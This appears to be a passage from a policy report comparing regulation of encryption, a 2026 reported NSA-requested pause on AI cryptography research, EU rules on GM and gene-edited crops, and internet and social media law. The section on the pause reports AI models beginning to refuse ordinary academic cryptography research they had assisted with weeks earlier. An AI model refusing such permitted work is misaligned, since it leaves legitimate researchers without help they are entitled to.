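Critics also challenged the controls in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and US courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, which requires people to get official permission before they publish. The main question was whether source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, is speech or a machine component. It is plausibly both, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another and a computer can turn it into a working product.

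Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled in his favour. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one, holding that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

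The Ninth Circuit's decision in Bernstein has no force as precedent, though people still cite it as having settled the matter. The court withdrew it in September 1999 and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed its rules, and the larger panel sent the case back to the district court without deciding it. In 2003 the district court dismissed what remained, after the government said it would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein. The district court's earlier rulings for Bernstein can still persuade other judges but do not bind them.

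Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands. But the court did not strike down the export controls. It said that courts should also consider what code does, and that the government may regulate code if it can show a sufficiently important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine the new export rules.

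### Why the government retreated

The government relaxed the controls in several steps, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in detail.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over commercial encryption. Companies may export 56-bit products if they agree to add key recovery, a form of key escrow, within two years |
| 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products to most countries without that promise. Insurers, medical users and some online merchants abroad may buy stronger ones |
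| January 2000 | After a technical review, companies may export retail products with keys of any length to anyone outside seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism |

The supply of encryption from abroad made the controls hard to defend. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. But foreign products had been available for years, and licensing officials were allowed to ignore them. Arms export law did not require the State Department to consider what foreigners could already buy. When the Commerce Department took over licensing in 1996, the president set aside the rule that would have required it to consider this. The government also tried to reduce the foreign supply. In December 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed to review exports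 of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Less than a year later, the United States announced it would remove most of its own limits.

Industry pressure explains the timing and order of the concessions better. Banks got relief first, then insurers, hospitals and online shops, roughly as each came to depend on the internet. Companies also had allies in Congress, where several committees approved bills to loosen the controls. Two House committees made one of these bills much more restrictive, and none became law. Congress therefore did not force the change, though the threat of legislation probably still mattered.

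The courts had a narrower influence. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government four months before the administration announced its largest concession, and the final rules were particularly lenient on source code. The lawsuits may well explain that leniency, but they do not explain well why the government freed ordinary retail products, which companies sold in a form that only computers could read. The Sixth Circuit decided *Junger* too late to influence the rules.

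These pressures reinforced each other. If American companies had been the only source of strong encryption, they could not have complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to ignore them.

### What the controls achieved and cost

The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, especially in mass-market software, where American companies dominated. Intelligence agencies may have benefited greatly, but the evidence is secret. Police benefited less. The US courts' annual *Wiretap Report* recorded 22 wiretaps in 2000 in which investigators encountered encryption, and it did not stop them from getting the content in any of those cases.

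Part of the expected harm did arrive, about two decades late. In 2012 the same series recorded, for the first time, cases in which encryption prevented investigators from deciphering intercepted communications, and by 2019 there were several hundred a year. By then apps and phones encrypted messages automatically, whereas users in the 1990s usually had to take extra steps. But the figures count only attempted wiretaps, and investigators had meanwhile gained new sources of evidence, such as location records.

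The cost to industry is also uncertain. Kehl and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s experts were projecting billions of dollars in lost sales, but these were forecasts, and companies had a reason to prefer high ones. The effect on security is better established, because the weak products went to ordinary users whom the government was not trying to spy on.

Some of that weakness outlasted the rules by 15 years. In 2015 researchers found that major web browsers and many websites still supported the deliberately weakened encryption options that programmers had added for export in the 1990s. An eavesdropper could exploit them against people who thought they had modern protection, and the NSA's public website was among those affected. Although the limit had been easy to repeal, companies then had to remove the weakened options from software all over the world.

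### The request to pause AI research on cryptography

The government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s, but in 2026 it worried that AI would undermine encryption already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

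The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The reports rely on unnamed sources and differ on what happened next. The Yeshiva World's *Code-Breaking Fears* (2026) cites a Reuters report that three companies froze sensitive work and that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers in the industry. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

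On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The same day, it and other US authorities said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week in which the price of bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

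OpenAI and Anthropic tried to ease concern with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as an argument against restricting such research at American companies.

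On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency could truthfully say it was not slowing AI even if it had asked for a halt to one sensitive line of research.

The most prominent opponent of a pause was Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care in disclosing discoveries, because defenders need time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest,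 having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also thought research controls would harm national security.

The history of public-key cryptography supports Goldwasser's point about containment, as does the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately. But a temporary pause can still be useful. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer, so even six months before rivals catch up would have some value. A delay would also protect some old secrets. The NSA warns, in a notice reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read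 later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied.

American officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. If theft is the main risk, a pause would gain time by leaving less to steal. If Chinese researchers are close to the same results on their own, a pause would mostly keep defenders from learning what to fix. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems.

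The secrecy may extend well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. The review of papers in the 1980s was also informal, but its terms were public and authors could refuse. Export controls, which the United States has since used on an AI model, had published rules that Bernstein and Junger could challenge in court. Nobody has published the conditions for ending the reported pause.

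University researchers were already affected by 8 December. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, wrote that AI models had begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research that they would have assisted with weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had just announced sweeping new limits. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the NSA could gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. Academics who ignored the agency in 1981 kept everything they needed for their work, whereas a cryptographer whom a few companies refuse to serve in 2026 loses access to the best research tools in the field.

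## The European Union and genetically modified crops

The safety guidelines of the 1970s confined organisms made with recombinant DNA to the laboratory. Genetically modified (GM) crops are made with the same technique, but farmers plant them in open fields, where pollen and seeds can spread. The European Union approved several in the 1990s, then none for more than five years, although no law required a halt. It then wrote precaution into permanent rules. In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that will relax those rules for many gene-edited plants, but most of the rules still applied late that year.

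### Fears and evidence in the late 1990s

Most GM crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain pests. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. North American farmers adopted both quickly from 1996, and by 1998 GM crops covered about 28 million hectares worldwide, very little of it in Europe.

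Critics feared that the new proteins would cause allergies, that the crops would breed with wild relatives and produce hard-to-kill weeds, and that Bt would poison harmless insects. Two experiments added to these fears. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed his work and found it too flawed to support any conclusion. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that nearly half of the monarch butterfly caterpillars they fed on leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen had died within four days. Field studies published two years later found that caterpillars outdoors were seldom exposed to enough pollen to harm them. The exception was Bt176, a maize variety the EU had approved in 1997, whose pollen was much more toxic.

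When the toxicologist José Domingo searched for published studies of the health effects of GM foods in 2000, he found very few. Europeans also had reason to distrust official assurances about food. After insisting for years that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. The first large shipments of GM soya reached European ports that autumn.

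### How approvals stopped

A 1990 directive banned the sale of GM crops in the EU without approval. If member states disagreed about an application, their governments voted on it in the Council. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for tracing and labelling GM products. Together they had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a majority.

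The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still approve crops when governments failed to agree, as it had done with Bt176, which most governments had declined to support. But it stopped pushing applications forward, and the EU approved no GM crop or food under these procedures between October 1998 and May 2004.

The five governments' stated condition for ending the halt concerned legislation, so no finding about the crops' safety would have met it.

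### Approval, tracing and labelling

The first stage of the new rules was Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 directive and is based partly on the precautionary principle. Companies must assess each crop's risks to health and the environment, including delayed and indirect effects, and monitor the crop after it goes on sale. An approval lasts at most ten years before the company has to renew it.

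Two regulations followed in 2003. One gave the scientific assessment of GM food and animal feed to the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The other requires every business in the supply chain to record which GM products it receives and passes on. Food must be labelled if any ingredient comes from a GM source, even when processing has removed all the modified DNA, as in refined oil. An ingredient is exempt if no more than 0.9% of it is GM, the GM material got in by accident, and the company could not reasonably have kept it out. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed also need no label. This is a large gap, because Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for its livestock, most of it GM.

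In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of a Bt sweetcorn, which ended the halt.

### The World Trade Organization ruling

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They challenged the general halt, delays to particular products, and bans that some member states had imposed on products the EU had already approved. They relied mainly on the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay" and to base health restrictions on a risk assessment. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also told the WTO panel that the halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research.

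The EU denied that a general halt existed. In September 2006 the panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. According to the WTO's summary of the ruling (2006), the halt had caused undue delay, as had the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in dispute.

The panel rejected the complainants' broader claim that the halt lacked a scientific basis. According to *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a one-page summary of the case, the panel held that the halt was a decision to postpone approval decisions and not itself a health measure, so the duty to carry out a risk assessment did not apply to it. The EU therefore lost because it had taken too long, but it kept its right to require approval.

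The nine national bans, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, fared worse. The panel found that none rested on a proper risk assessment. Austria, for example, defended its ban on a Bt maize with studies of possible harm to other insects, but had not evaluated how likely that harm was. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel held that this exception did not apply, because the evidence was sufficient and the EU's own scientists had already made an assessment. This standard is hard for governments to meet when a technology is young and some of its dangers may still be unidentified.

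The EU had also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The United States replied that it was only an "approach", with too many versions to be binding. In its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel called the question unsettled and declined to answer it because it could decide the case without an answer. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* (2006), a commentary on the panel's interim ruling, lists matters that were never in dispute, including whether GM products are safe and whether the EU's approval system complies with trade law.

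The ruling changed little on European farms. The EU did not appeal, and it later settled with Canada and Argentina. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the US complaint as pending.

### Yields, pesticides and profits

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM soya, maize and cotton from around the world, all based on farm surveys or field trials. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut the quantity of pesticide used by 37%. The profit figure allows for the higher price of GM seed. The effects differed greatly between the two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance.

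| Change compared with non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | +2% (not statistically significant) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (not statistically significant) |

The profit estimate for herbicide-tolerant crops comes from only nine sets of data, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 25% loss to a gain of more than 150%.

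Klümper and Qaim checked for several kinds of bias. Studies that acknowledged industry funding did not report results significantly different from those of other studies. Articles in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than those in other publications, which could mean that journals prefer large effects or that weaker studies are published elsewhere. Many of the original studies gave no sample size or measure of variation, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the more precise ones.

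Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage, and this is the most important finding for Europe. The regression implies that an insect-resistant crop in a rich country raises yields by about 18% according to journal articles based on simple farm surveys, but by only about 6% according to similar studies published outside journals. Spain, which has grown Bt maize since 1998, fits the lower end of this range. A survey published in 2008 found a gain of about 12% in Zaragoza, where the corn borer is a serious pest, and no significant gain in two other provinces.

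### Safety reviews

In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 130 projects and 500 independent research groups. It concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 2016, after examining about 900 publications. Their committee also compared the health of North Americans, who had eaten GM food for 20 years, with that of western Europeans, who had eaten very little. It found no differences attributable to GM food in the trends for cancer, obesity, diabetes or several other conditions. Such comparisons would probably reveal any large effect, though they would miss a small one.

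The National Academies' committee accepted that Bt crops reduce losses to insects, but found no sign that GM crops had made average American yields rise faster than before.

These reviews cover the crops sold so far, most of which first went through some safety assessment. They cannot show that a future crop with a different trait would be safe, which is a reasonable argument for examining new traits case by case. However, they do not support treating later varieties of Bt maize with as much suspicion as the first.

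### What Europe gave up

Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops raised farm incomes worldwide by $384.9 billion over that period, or $106 per hectare. Brookes is a consultant who acknowledged funding from seed companies in earlier editions. His total comes from the places that grow the crops, mainly the Americas and Asia, so it does not measure Europe's loss.

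In 2011 Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year by not growing more GM crops. This is a large sum for the farmers concerned but well under 1% of the value of EU farm output. In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim, the co-author of the meta-analysis, estimated that growing GM crops as widely as the United States does would cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 7.5% of those from EU agriculture. Most of the cut would come from higher yields in Europe, which would reduce the pressure to clear land elsewhere. The estimate therefore depends heavily on yield gains being as large in Europe as in the studies.

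Both figures probably overstate what the law alone cost, because many European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands around 1999. Even if the law had let farmers plant GM crops, they might have struggled to sell them as food. But neither figure includes crops that nobody developed because Europe looked like a hopeless market. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for European farmers.

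### Weeds, seed companies and the right to refuse

When farmers spray the same herbicide over vast areas every year, the few weeds that can survive it multiply. Glyphosate-resistant weeds have spread widely in the United States since 2000. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist critical of GM crops, estimated that by 2011 herbicide-tolerant crops had increased American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms, while Bt crops had reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a poor guide to harm, since glyphosate is less toxic than many of the products it replaced. But seed companies responded to the resistant weeds with crops that tolerate older herbicides as well. One of these herbicides, dicamba, drifts easily, and in 2017 it damaged an estimated 1.5 million hectares of American soya that could not tolerate it.

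Britain used the European halt to study how herbicide-tolerant crops affect farmland wildlife. For each of several crops, researchers split more than 60 fields, planting one half of each with a GM herbicide-tolerant variety and the other with a conventional one. In 2003 they reported that the GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than the conventional crops, which is bad for farmland birds, but that the GM maize had more. The differences came from how farmers used herbicides on each crop, not from the added gene. Laboratory tests or a few more years of waiting would not have revealed this.

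Critics also object to the power of seed companies. After a series of mergers that ended in 2018, four companies sold roughly half of the world's commercial seed, and patents can stop farmers from saving GM seed to replant. Strict regulation probably increases the companies' power, because it adds to development costs that few small firms can afford. A study commissioned by the industry in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulatory approval.

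The right to refuse GM products does not depend on evidence of harm. SAFE (2026), a European consumer group, says it does not object to the newest gene-editing techniques as such, but that people should know what they are buying. That is a good argument for labels, and perhaps for rules that keep GM pollen out of organic fields, but a weak one for a ban, which takes the choice away from people who would buy the product.

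### Why the rules were hard to lift

EU law had no provision for automatically reducing the tests on a GM crop when similar crops had a good safety record. Some testing requirements became stricter even as reassuring evidence accumulated. In 2013 the Commission made 90-day feeding trials on rodents compulsory for most new GM foods, though EFSA had recommended them only where earlier tests gave a reason for concern. By contrast, *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* credits the growing evidence on GM crops with prompting several African countries to revise their rules.

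The voting rules made it hard to reach any decision. Approving or rejecting a crop takes a qualified majority, which today means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments have almost never reached one, so the Commission has had to decide alone. It has usually approved imports, which farmers need for feed, but has been reluctant to impose cultivation on unwilling countries. In 2001, a company applied for approval of an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed it and only five supported it, but under the weighted votes of the time, 19 was not enough to reject it. The rules then called for the Commission to approve the maize, but it did not.

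In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting each country opt out of growing a GM crop even if the EU had approved it. A government may cite land use, farm policy or economic effects, but may not contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risks. This let governments be more candid about their reasons than they had been with earlier national bans, when they presented partly political objections as scientific ones. By October, seventeen countries and four regions in two others had opted out. Supporters hoped that countries able to ban a crop at home would stop blocking its approval for the rest of the EU, but votes on 1507 and two other maizes in 2017 were again inconclusive.

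Public opinion gave politicians little reason to promote GM food. In a 2010 EU survey, 61% of respondents disagreed that governments should encourage it and 23% agreed. The existing crops mostly benefit farmers and seed companies, so shoppers had no obvious benefit to weigh against the risk, even if it was small or imaginary.

### Gene editing and the 2026 law

Newer techniques forced the EU to reconsider how it regulates GM crops. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool described in 2012, lets breeders change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species. Breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU exempted those methods from its GM rules because of their safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the new techniques. A crop with one precise edit therefore needed full GM approval,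 even though crops with thousands of random mutations were exempt.

In 2023, the Commission proposed a separate law for gene-edited plants. Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, divides these plants into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes both.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Those with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | All other gene-edited plants |
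| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant belongs in the category | Risk assessment and approval, as for other GM crops |
| Labels | On seed bags only, with a public database of varieties | On products throughout the supply chain |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The law passed narrowly. The 18 governments in favour represented about 66% of the EU's population, and the required share was 65%. Six governments voted against it and three, including Germany's, abstained (Council of the EU, 2026).

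A plant cannot enter category 1 if its new trait is herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide. Excluding herbicide tolerance makes sense, given what happened with resistant weeds. The other exclusion is harder to defend on the evidence, since insect resistance has the best record of any trait for raising yields and reducing spraying. Older GM crops gain nothing from the reform, even those that farmers have grown for 30 years, because the EU has in effect relaxed its rules based on a plant's resemblance to conventional ones rather than its safety record. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

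Critics think the law loosens the rules too much. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), written while the law was a draft, calls the law's threshold of 20 genetic changes arbitrary and warns that over 90% of gene-edited plants could avoid a compulsory environmental risk assessment. The number of changes is a crude measure of danger, because a single change can make a plant toxic. But conventional breeding can also produce a toxic plant, and EU law does not require an environmental risk assessment for conventionally bred plants.

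In September 2026 Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to strike the law down, and a group led by a German organic breeding association sued separately, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling that gene-edited plants are GM organisms. That ruling interpreted the 2001 directive, which legislators can change, so Slovakia will probably need a broader argument, such as the EU treaties' commitment to precaution. The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission still has to write the detailed procedures for verifying plants. Until the law applies on 17 July 2028, breeders need full GM approval for every gene-edited plant they want to sell.

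## The internet and social media, which governments largely left alone

Shortly before the European Union stopped approving GM crops, the US government decided to let the internet develop with few new rules. It estimated that about 40 million people were online in 1996, mostly using email, discussion groups and simple web pages. Facebook opened in 2004, but the laws and court decisions of the 1990s still applied to social media. Governments made serious efforts to change them only after billions of people had accounts.

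### Section 230

In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. Four years later a New York court decided that a rival service, Prodigy, was responsible for what a user had posted, because Prodigy removed some offensive messages and so resembled a publisher. This made it legally safer for a company not to moderate its site at all.

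In February 1996 Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services two protections. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so if a user defames a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum. A service is also not liable for damages when it removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

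Section 230 does not protect a company from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and it does not cover material the company helped create. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. The law does not require a service to be politically neutral, although many people believe it does.

Courts read Section 230 more broadly than Congress may have intended. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose after someone posted fake advertisements on America Online (AOL) for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, listing Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which he said was slow to act. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts, and most other courts adopted this reading.

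Supporters of permissionless innovation often cite the internet as their best example. They usually rely on the courts to deal with harm after it occurs. But Congress both declined to restrict the internet in advance and removed much of that remedy through Section 230, which protected online companies from lawsuits that a newspaper would have faced.

### The 1997 Framework

In July 1997, the White House set out its policy on online business in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, who led the work, called it a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

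The administration's reasons were mostly practical. Private companies had driven the internet's expansion, and business models were changing so quickly that new rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". Rules for telephones and broadcasting might not suit a decentralised network. The administration also worried that bad rules would become entrenched. It wanted a worldwide agreement against internet tariffs before other countries introduced them and "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

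The Framework did allow for some government action. It supported laws against fraud and piracy, and it recommended monitoring electronic payment experiments case by case because officials might have to step in later. It also warned companies that the government might act if they did not protect children's personal information. Congress acted in 1998, requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Many sites responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users for their date of birth, but children soon learned to enter a false one.

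### *Reno v. ACLU*

Congress had also tried to restrict the internet. Other parts of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck down these provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), except where they covered obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect.

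The Court accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim, but found the law vague and far too broad. A parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could have gone to prison. Age checks did not solve the problem, because most non-commercial sites could not afford them and no reliable method existed for chat rooms. The ruling struck down most of the Act's restrictions on online companies but left their protection under Section 230 in place, because that section was not at issue in the case.

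### What people gained

*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimated how much Americans would have to be paid to give up various online services for a year. The median was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Most of the choices were hypothetical, so the amounts are rough, but their order suggests that social media provided a small part of what people gained from the internet. The US government estimates that the digital economy, including telecommunications and computer hardware, made up about 10% of national output in 2022.

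It is hard to say how much of this the legal protection caused. Review sites, forums and Wikipedia would have been much riskier to run if people could sue the host over any user's mistake. But in 2000 the European Union also exempted hosts from liability for illegal material they did not know about, and far fewer large internet companies grew up there. Lenient law probably helped but was not sufficient.

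### Social media and adolescent mental health

Critics have blamed social media for many harms, including political polarisation and the spread of incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The alleged harm to adolescents' mental health has influenced legislation the most. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the previous year rose from about 8% in 2011 to about 20% in 2021, then fell to about 15% in 2024. The rise coincided with the spread of smartphones and social media, but this is only weak evidence that they caused it.

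Better evidence comes from Facebook's launch, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. That would move a student from the middle of the group to a position worse than about 53% of the others.

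For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and another team found that deactivating for six weeks rather than one improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

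Other researchers find little or no effect. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This finding is a correlation and covers screens of all kinds. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and found no average effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe that social media is a major cause of the rise in depression, objected that he had combined day-long experiments with others lasting weeks, and that people who quit for a day may mainly experience withdrawal.

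The effects found in the best studies are too small to explain the rise in teenage depression. If distress follows a bell curve and 8% of teenagers are above the threshold for depression, a shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to about 9%. Reaching 20% would take a shift more than six times as large.

But these studies may miss the effects that matter most. Nearly all the participants were adults, and when the college students were studied, Facebook had no smartphone app and, for most of the period, no news feed. Deactivation experiments also take one person off a platform while everyone else stays. If teenagers suffer because their whole social life has moved online, quitting by themselves might not help and could make things worse. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, American college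 students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but were willing to pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether social media's harm to whole groups could account for the difference. A trial planned in Bradford, England, may help answer the question because it will limit social media use for entire year groups of pupils.

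### The EU Digital Services Act

The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and the Act has applied in full since February 2024. Hosts are still not liable for illegal material they do not know about, but platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental health. These platforms must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. No platform may use profiling to target advertisements at children. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

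The duty to assess risks suits a technology that keeps changing, because legislators do not have to identify dangerous features in advance. It also leaves much to the companies' judgement, and enforcement has been slow. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million on X, in December 2025. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the law.

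### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep them off, and neither children nor parents face penalties.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. Surveys of children are a better guide to the ban's effect than the number of accounts removed.

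| Survey | Who took part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Online safety regulator, March to April 2026 | About 1,000 parents and children aged 10 to 15 | The share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% |
| University of Newcastle, three months after the law began | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms |
| James Cook and Deakin Universities, July 2026 | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one |

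The regulator's figures come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Xinhua reported the other two studies in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) and *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The surveys measure different things, since a child can watch YouTube without an account, but they all show that most children who used social media before the law still do.

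Most of the children who still had accounts had not needed much ingenuity to keep them. Half told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. About 37% had listed themselves as 16 or older.

Australia's social media law was meant to change what is normal among teenagers, and early evidence suggested it might. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. But a third of parents were unaware that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks, up from 23% before the law. A University of Chicago study led by Bursztyn found that the share of under-age users staying off the apps fell from up to a quarter in the first few months to 6% by the middle of 2026, according to IT之家's *澳大利亚全球首创青少年社媒禁令上路一周年，却仍能被假生日绕过* (2026).

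Most children reported little or no change in their well-being after three months. This is almost no evidence either way on whether social media is harmful, because so few of the children had stopped using it.

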